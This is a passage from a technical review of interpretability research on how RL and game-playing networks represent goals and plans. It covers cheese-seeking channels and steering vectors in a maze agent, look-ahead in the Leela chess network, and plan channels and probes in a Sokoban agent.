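Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. This is likely, but the edit also imitates cheese crudely, writing the same number into eleven channels that would normally take different values. A fairer comparison would copy the eleven channels' values from a maze with cheese on the target square and measure the path probability again. Any remaining gap would have to come from outside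 those channels.

### Adding and subtracting whole-layer vectors

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once, without choosing channels. For a given maze, they computed a steering vector, the "cheese vector", by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese, both taken with the mouse on its starting square. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step of an episode. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would head for the cheese at the decision square. Random vectors of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to general damage.

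On the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. After the mouse moves, the match is still exact while the cheese is far enough from both the mouse and the starting square, because each activation in this layer depends only on a patch of the image, and no patch then contains the cheese together with either of them. The researchers present the result as non-trivial because an exact match is not guaranteed once the mouse moves. The edit is thus close to deleting the cheese from the picture. In several mazes the agent behaved as it did with the cheese removed, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

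Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that the network already detects the cheese perfectly well, so a stronger signal in the same place makes no difference. The +5.5 edit fits this explanation, since it put a signal where there was no cheese and attracted the agent.

The second vector came from Grietzer's observation that the agent is more attracted to the top right when it can reach the extreme corner. Turner opened a path to the corner of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the terms, but its appendix agrees with Turner's description.) The effects were the opposite of the first vector's. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner in many mazes, while subtracting it had essentially no effect. Turner could not explain why.

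One explanation may cover both vectors. On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector produces the activations of a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector produces those of a maze with an open path. The network could receive either of these mazes as ordinary input, and it already behaves differently in them. The two failed operations do not correspond to any maze, because one doubles the signal for cheese that is already there and the other removes the signal for a path that was never open. If this is right, the vectors mainly change what the network detects in the maze.

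Mini and colleagues propose instead that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner, and that the top-right vector raises it. In that case, subtracting the vector should have lowered the priority, and the unmodified agent is drawn to the corner strongly enough for a drop to show. Turner also found that vectors from small mazes could draw the agent to the middle of a large one. Small mazes are padded with empty space in the image, so the corner of a small maze may well lie near where the middle of a large one would be. Turner's finding would make sense if the vector marks a place in the image, but not if it encodes a general preference for corners.

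When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Small changes in the vectors' strength did not break the policy. In one maze, adding half the top-right vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one, but adding twenty times the vector broke the policy. Turner then tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks. It worked on all of those that clearly seek cheese, so the original result was probably not due to a lucky choice of network. But all 15 networks share an architecture and a task, and retargeting has failed in some other agents.

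### What kind of goal representation, and in which unit

The channels Mini and colleagues found represent the target's location. A reader of the original post objected that channel 55 might only encode a belief about where the cheese is, which is different from a motivation to get it. A member of the team replied that by "motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a place that moves with the cheese. The representation of the location is part of that computation, so editing it does change a motivation under this definition.

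This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it leaves out how strongly the cheese attracts the agent compared with the corner. Channel 55 marks the cheese in different parts of the maze, whereas the agent often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. Mini and colleagues did not identify a planned route, or a stored value for the cheese that one could increase or decrease.

The choice seems to happen later in the network. A post from July 2023, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer and found that many of its channels correspond to a direction to move in. Following those directions led to the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 region, but often led to the corner when it was elsewhere. According to the post, some components push towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and the agent takes the action with the larger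 total. If so, the network locates the cheese correctly but misuses the location. This account also fits shard theory, the hypothesis behind the maze project, which holds that training gives an agent several drives that different situations activate.

Changing the activation of a single neuron redirects the agent, but that neuron represents cheese at only one position. Being able to send the agent anywhere in the maze requires all 256 neurons in the channel, so the channel is the better unit here.

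One channel is only part of the representation. Zeroing channel 55 had a mild effect, and editing eleven channels worked better than editing one, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of each edit separately. Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant, though the channels are not identical. They found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. Attribution also indicated that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. A member of the team described the channels as gates to slightly different computations, each favouring going to the cheese under its own conditions.

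These results can be explained without superposition. The 11% of actions that changed in the resampling test might have changed because the channels carry traces of things other than the cheese, or because the transplanted activations didn't match the new maze. A probe on all 128 channels might have recovered the cheese's location more completely. The maze study doesn't compare probing with selecting individual channels, though researchers have since done so on a Sokoban agent.

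### Which properties of an object become the goal

The maze agent had two competing targets, an object and a place. An agent may also learn to follow any of an object's properties, such as its colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour over shape.

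Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in many more agents. They use "features" to mean the colours and shapes of objects in the environment, not directions in a network's activation space. They inferred the agents' preferences from behaviour alone, so an agent that prefers red objects might have a channel for red, several channels that together indicate red, or a less tidy representation.

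Their goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each on one object, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object. This gave 108 agents, and variants with unrewarded distractor objects brought the total to 298. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, for 100 episodes per pair.

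The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as the Elo system does for chess players, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would prefer in held-out pairs. Excluding near ties, 89.7% of the predictions were correct. Training did not require this consistency, since many of the agents had never seen two objects at once. An agent can therefore behave as if it placed a value on each object, although this doesn't show that its network stores such values.

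Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour mattered more with the yellow gem. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. Image resolution may be one reason for the difference. Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide, while the squares of a 25×25 maze in a 64×64 image are less than three pixels wide, too small to show much of a shape.

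Earlier goals also left traces. To model this, Brown and Young describe each agent by ten latent variables *w*, compared with the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object with features φ gets the score φ·*Sw*, where the matrix *S* sets how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how far this spills over to others. Without distractors, training on an object moves the score towards a fixed level *V*. If training runs to convergence, the result is

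$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{V-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Suppose *V* is 2, all features are equally easy to learn with no spillover, and *w* starts at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red already supplies 1 of the required 2. Red and cross split the missing 1 evenly, so red rises to 1.5 and cross rises to only 0.5, half what it would have reached without the first stage. Diamond stays at 1, although it no longer brings any reward.

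The real agents showed all three effects: old values persisted, shared features grew stronger, and new features gained less value when the agents could rely on a familiar one. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could substantially change the agents' final preferences.

The model also predicted new cases reasonably well. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The average error, measured as KL divergence (zero is perfect), was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. Over the whole dataset, a version that used only the last goal did clearly worse than the full model (0.204 against 0.151). A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well (0.153), so order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters in some cases.

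Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the ranking of features may not hold in other setups. Still, their method could help researchers name the candidate goals, which is the first step of a search like the maze study. If an agent was trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, for example, it would be worth looking for channels that respond to diamonds as well as crosses.

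## Detecting look-ahead: future moves in a chess network

The maze study found channels that mark where the cheese is, but no planned route to it. The best-known evidence of plans comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, uses look-ahead. Look-ahead here means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. The alternative was that the network relies on heuristics about the current position, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight because that usually helps.

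The full engine combines the network with a tree search that explores many continuations before each move. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes in one board and outputs probabilities for all legal moves in a single pass, so any look-ahead must happen inside it. The network still plays well without search; a slightly smaller Leela network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without it, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

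The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so every square has its own vector of 768 numbers after each layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight, called an attention entry, that sets how much one square receives from the other. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

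### Choosing puzzles and corruptions

Many positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4.

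The researchers used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter the puzzles. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, since simple heuristics might then be enough to solve it. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network that fails a puzzle to contain its solution. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. Otherwise the third move might depend on the reply, leaving no single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

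Activation patching also requires a second, "corrupted" board. The researchers generated variants of each puzzle by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece. They kept a variant if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. (A move with probability *p* has log odds of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).) They excluded variants that made the solver's position much better, because Leela might then simply prefer a stronger new move. From the rest, they picked the variant that changed the weak network's output least.

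Without these filters, a change to the position could spoil the knight move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking g6. Patching would then mostly reveal how the network detects attacked squares. A change that affects only the stronger network is more likely to matter because of later moves. Still, a large network can also have better heuristics than a small one, so a puzzle that the weak network fails is hard but may be solvable without look-ahead.

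### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square's vector at a time, after a single layer, from a run on the corrupted board into a run on the original. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the largest reduction in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, which takes 50% to 37%.

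The square with the largest effect changed with depth. In early layers it was the corrupted square (h6 in the running example), the only one where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it was the third move's target (h4), and in the last layers it was the first move's target (g6), which the network uses to score the move.

Patching the squares that pieces leave had little effect, as did patching the target square of the opponent's reply when it differed from the solver's squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. Their evidence therefore covers the solver's next move but not the full sequence leading to it.

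### From the future move to the present one

For h4 to influence the choice of g6, information has to pass between the two squares. When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

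They then set this entry to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention entries that the network computes for each board. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only way that future moves affect the present one.

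Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of the network's 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could determine what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from passing information out of that move's target square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

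### A bilinear probe

The patching results show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network encodes which square it is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find it:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\big)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the target squares of the first and third moves, and *h<sub>y</sub>* is the network's vector at square *y*. The learned matrices *U* and *V* each compress a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and the dot product of the two results is the score for square *y*. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the constant *c* cancels out because it is the same for every square. The first move comes from Leela's output.

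The probe is bilinear, meaning that its score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. It scores how well a pair of squares fits together, whereas an ordinary linear probe would score each square alone. Scoring pairs suits the task because the right third move depends on the first. Attention heads also score pairs of squares this way, and the researchers copied the probe's form from the head L12H12. If the probe succeeds, the third move is in a format that a single attention head could read.

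After layer 12, the probe correctly predicted the third move's target square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not just computing the answers itself. But random weights can also make board information harder to read, so a probe on the raw board, like the one Bush and colleagues used as a control in Sokoban, would have been a useful addition.

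The 92% accuracy applies to forced lines that Leela solves, and would probably be lower in ordinary positions. An advantage of this selection is that the probe predicts a move the network itself would make, since Leela gives the third move a probability of at least 50% when it reaches that position.

### Longer lines and alternatives

The first two moves have the same target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the selected puzzles, this happens because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. In the other 17% of selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the key link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other entries combined.

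Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this difference in the same network. Cruz labels puzzles by the target squares of the first three moves. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes to another, while in a 123 puzzle all three go to different squares. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, but no single head mattered much for 123 puzzles.

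In longer lines, the fifth move's target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. Cruz suggests that L12H12 responds to a capture on one square followed by a move to another, whether at the start of the line or later. If so, the network reuses one mechanism at several depths. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. Heads in other chess networks can also have narrow functions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's work on a small network in which one head suppresses aimless knight moves.

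Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, which includes the solver's next three moves after the present one. The evidence is weakest at the seventh move, where probe accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several. Cruz studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gives a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that the network represents both lines to some extent. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one favoured move will raise the other's even if the network evaluates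 them separately.

Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Both would count as look-ahead if they use a representation of a future move. They might differ on unfamiliar positions, where pattern matching would be more likely to fail. Neither study gives a full algorithm that would show which one the network uses.

### From whole squares to sparse features

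The units in these experiments are coarse. Mini and colleagues studied one channel across all positions in the maze, and Jenner and colleagues patched all 768 numbers at one square. The vector at h4 may encode the planned rook move, the piece on the square and the pieces attacking it, and patching replaces all of this at once. An attention link is a narrower target, but it still carries everything the head reads from the square.

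Neither unit is a neuron or a sparse feature. The probe comes closer to a specific representation because it reads only 32 combinations of the 768 numbers, but Jenner and colleagues did not edit those combinations to see whether the chosen move would change. They also did not write in a different third move, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese location. The chess interventions show that the network depends on the information at h4, but they do not isolate the part that encodes the plan.

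Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for finer units in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. Each transcoder approximates one of the network's MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used a similar method for attention. For each of the 15 layers, they trained 16,384 features of each kind, with 30 active per square.

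Three chess players rated how consistent each unit's activations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The transcoder features averaged 4.15, the attention features 3.73 and the MLP neurons 2.05. These ratings support using features rather than single neurons to interpret a network's activations, but they do not show that features are better for changing what the network does.

In one case study by Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture a higher one. One feature detects the player's own pawns. When the researchers removed its contribution at g2, where White has a pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board instead raised it to 91.7%. Because the two results are so close, the feature is very probably how the network records this pawn.

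They also found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook does not defend. Copying its activation to h7 cut the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated h7 as defended. This edit is more precise than replacing everything at h7 because it adds only this feature.

Lin and colleagues also traced look-ahead in a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. Several features for rook attacks were active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 passed this information to g6. This result matches the earlier finding and shows in more detail what the vector at h4 contains. But a single position doesn't show how often the same features take part in look-ahead.

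The features also capture only part of what the network computes. They explained more than 60% of the variance in each block's output, but the attention features did worst in the middle layers, where Jenner and colleagues had found the third move to be important. The features may therefore miss some of the information about future moves.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. Many of these features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary.

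### Why a plan is not yet a goal of winning

These studies provide evidence of a plan. The information at h4 concerns where the rook will go. This does not imply that the network also represents checkmate as desirable or chooses moves in order to win.

This distinction matters because of how Leela's developers train the network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that BT4's policy output learns to match how often a tree search visited each move, while a separate value output learns to predict the game's result. The developers trained the network in Jenner and colleagues' study in much the same way, on searches guided by an earlier network. The policy therefore learned to imitate a search for winning moves, but look-ahead would be just as useful for imitating a search for losing ones.

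Finding a goal in the sense of value would require changing a representation of how good an outcome is and checking whether the network chose different lines. Jenner and colleagues did not study the value output. Lin and colleagues found two good candidates among the features in the last layer of BT4. One is active across the whole board when the network predicts a likely win, and the other when it predicts a likely loss. The features matched these descriptions in 90% and 83% of the cases examined, respectively. However, the policy and value outputs share the same layers, so these features might serve only the value output. Intervening on them would be the natural next experiment.

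### When the plan does not decide the move

A network may compute a winning line but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had examined. They used a version of the logit lens, which feeds the activations of an intermediate layer into the output head. This shows which move the network would output if the later layers added nothing.

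In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate. The network's final choice was usually a quiet move, while the winning line usually involved a sacrifice.

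Look-ahead was clearly present in these unsolved puzzles too, though its effects were somewhat smaller. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests to check whether look-ahead had failed and the intermediate layer was right by luck. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Cutting the same link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

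In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the last feed-forward block could have overridden it. However, the last layer raises the network's playing strength from about 1,670 to 2,270 Elo, so this block is not harmful in general.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used scores from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, for properties such as king safety and threats. For a property *c*, the preference of layer ℓ in position *s* is

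$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

where π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that the layer assigns to move *m*, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after that move. If a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.2 to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 8 − 4 = 4. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

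The researchers then computed steering vectors that lower these safety preferences. The best one, applied just before the last layer, reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. It raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random vectors did much worse.

This is causal evidence that a push towards aggressive play restores many of the solutions, but it is less clear that the push removes the particular preference that had overridden them. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so there was no earlier solution to recover. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, so a vector that makes the network more aggressive will help with many of them for that reason alone. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify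 how the network implements its preference for safety.

They did rule out one simple explanation, that the training objective favoured the quiet moves. When they ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. Had these positions occurred in training, the policy would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the solution. The most likely explanation is that cautious play works well in most games, and the network also plays cautiously in the rare positions where caution is wrong.

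The value output also disagreed with the policy. When the researchers gave the network the positions after each move, it rated the position after the winning move above the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The policy did not have these ratings when it chose, because they require separate runs on later boards. Even so, one can't infer the policy's choices from the values the same network assigns to outcomes.

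### Inferring a goal from a mechanism

Finding a look-ahead mechanism that leads to checkmate is not enough to conclude that the network is trying to give checkmate. In a forgotten puzzle, the mechanism has a measurable effect on the winning move's probability, but other parts of the network have a larger effect, and the network plays a different move. The same may happen when the maze agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

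Inferences from behaviour can also fail. Someone who sees only the quiet move might conclude that Leela had missed the checkmate. To claim that a network has a goal, one needs to know both that it has a plan and how much weight the network gives that plan when it conflicts with something else. Forgotten puzzles are useful because they provide such conflicts. However, the look-ahead experiments do not show whether the network pursues a win with a poor estimate of the risks or has separate tendencies to attack and to stay safe, with no common aim behind them.

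Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a related gap in Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating. They studied positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate at every rating. These concepts describe the current board, which does not change with the rating, so the result is little evidence about plans.

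Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, using activations from the highest rating setting. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 80.0%, although the new layer had never seen activations from those settings. The activations at low ratings therefore already contained the information needed for a better move. Strengthening relevant features from a sparse autoencoder raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

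In both Leela and Maia-2, the activations can support a better move than the one the network makes. This is a failure by the standard of Leela's training target, but Maia-2's developers trained it to make the mistakes a weak player would make. Probes could give similar results on both networks, so a researcher also needs evidence about training, or about behaviour across many positions, to tell a failed attempt to win from a successful imitation.

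## Channels against probes on one network: plans in Sokoban

Sokoban allows a finer comparison of units than the chess experiments, which replaced a square's whole vector. Researchers have edited one Sokoban network's plans both along directions found by probes and in individual channels.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. During training, the agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

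The network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each. Before every move it runs all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. Each layer keeps a state that carries over between ticks and between moves. The training is model-free, so the network is given neither a search procedure nor a model of what its actions will do.

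At each tick, a layer updates a memory *c* and a hidden state *h*:

$$c=f\odot c_{\text{prev}}+i\odot j,\qquad h=o\odot\tanh(c)$$

The layer computes *i*, *j*, *f* and *o* by applying 3×3 filters to the encoded board, another layer's state and its own previous state. The values of *i* and *o* lie between −1 and 1, while *j* and *f* lie between 0 and 1. The layer uses these values in entry-by-entry products, which give it a privileged basis.

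If the network builds a plan in its memory, extra time before the first move should help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC and showed it the first board repeatedly before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent also seems to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that began in the first five steps.

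This behaviour suggests planning but doesn't prove it. In the discussion of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the same network, a reader asked whether the network might use the extra time only to extract more complex features of the current board, as a deeper network without memory would. Answering this requires looking at the activations.

### Reading and steering plans with probes

Bush and colleagues also trained single-square probes for the agent approach direction, meaning the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, if it ever does. Both these probes and the ones for box push direction did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved their results on the activations, although it helped a lot on the raw board. The network therefore stores its prediction for a square mostly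 at that square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also changed before the agent moved. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks it switched to a longer route that worked. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by, which is hard to explain if the network was only processing the current board more thoroughly.

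To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

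| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most of these tests. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors was 37.9 percentage points. Anything that disrupts the activations along the short route can probably send the agent the other way, so disruption may also explain part of the probes' success. The most convincing result is for boxes at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

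### Plans that one can read from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study by eye and found that many represent the plan directly. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Reading such a channel requires no probe, but it takes some care because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and some represent a planned move with a negative value.

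| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which represent a plan. The entity channels mostly represent the targets' locations, much as the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network represent the cheese's location.

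A channel might look like a plan only because the board makes one route obvious. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from five features of the current board and 12 features of the moves that the agent later made. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations. With the board features alone, the correlation was 0.21, so most of what the regression explains in these channels depends on future moves.

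Some path channels best predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others best predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term right channel is active and suppresses the short-term down channel, while a long-term down channel stores the second push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term down channel.

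Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these channels to carry its plan from one step to the next. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero, so the network could compute the channel only from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by only 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

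The result only shows which channels the network needs for memory. The 37 other channels include the eight next-action channels, and editing those changes the agent's move almost every time. The ablation doesn't disable them because the network can recompute them when needed.

### Channel edits against probe edits

The probes from the 2024 study and the path channels belong to the same network, so one can compare them fairly directly. In both cases, the researchers edited the activations during ordinary play to make the agent take a different action. The table gives the share of cases in which this worked.

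| Target of the edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |

The channels did better than the probe in both comparisons. The difference is large for the agent's movements, but for the boxes it is under four percentage points and the error margins overlap. The probe would work almost as well for someone who only wanted to redirect boxes.

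The scoring is also generous. The probe figures are what Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues call the best case, and the probes' averages are much lower, at 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. The averages use three times as many data points, apparently because they count each of the three alternative actions separately, while the best case counts an edit as a success if any of them worked. The channel scores also use the best-case rule, so they don't show how often a channel edit produces a particular action.

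The agent probe's 20.7% and the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved when they steered the agent come from different networks and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. Bush and colleagues' network received a symbolic description of an 8×8 board and trained for 250 million steps, while the other received a 10×10 colour image and trained for two billion. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the edited part of the route was a walk to the boxes, where the agent's own path matters. In ordinary play the agent is often pushing a box, and then the box plan determines its next step. Taufeeque and colleagues did not filter out those cases, which they say is why even the agent-movement channels scored only 53.2%.

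This can't explain why the agent probe did so much worse than the agent channels, since the researchers filtered neither test. Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is that the probes also put weight on channels that are merely correlated with the plan. To see why this matters, one has to look at how the researchers made the edits. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple of the probe's vector *p*, as one would with an ordinary steering vector, made the agent act randomly. They therefore looked for the smallest change to the activations *h* that brings the probe's score up to a chosen level α:

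$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

This changes each channel in proportion to its weight in the probe. Suppose channel A controls the agent's move and channel B only tends to be active at the same time. If both are noisy, a probe that averages them will predict the move better than one that uses A alone, so training may give each a weight of 1. To raise the score from 0 to 2, the edit adds 1 to A and 1 to B. The change to B has no effect on the move, and A changes by only half as much as it would with a probe that uses A alone. Raising α would change A more, but it would also move B further from its normal values.

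The same weights do no harm when a probe is used only for prediction. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that linear probes on all channels predicted the agent's next action about as accurately as the best individual channels. A probe can therefore be as good as a channel for predicting the agent's actions but worse for changing them.

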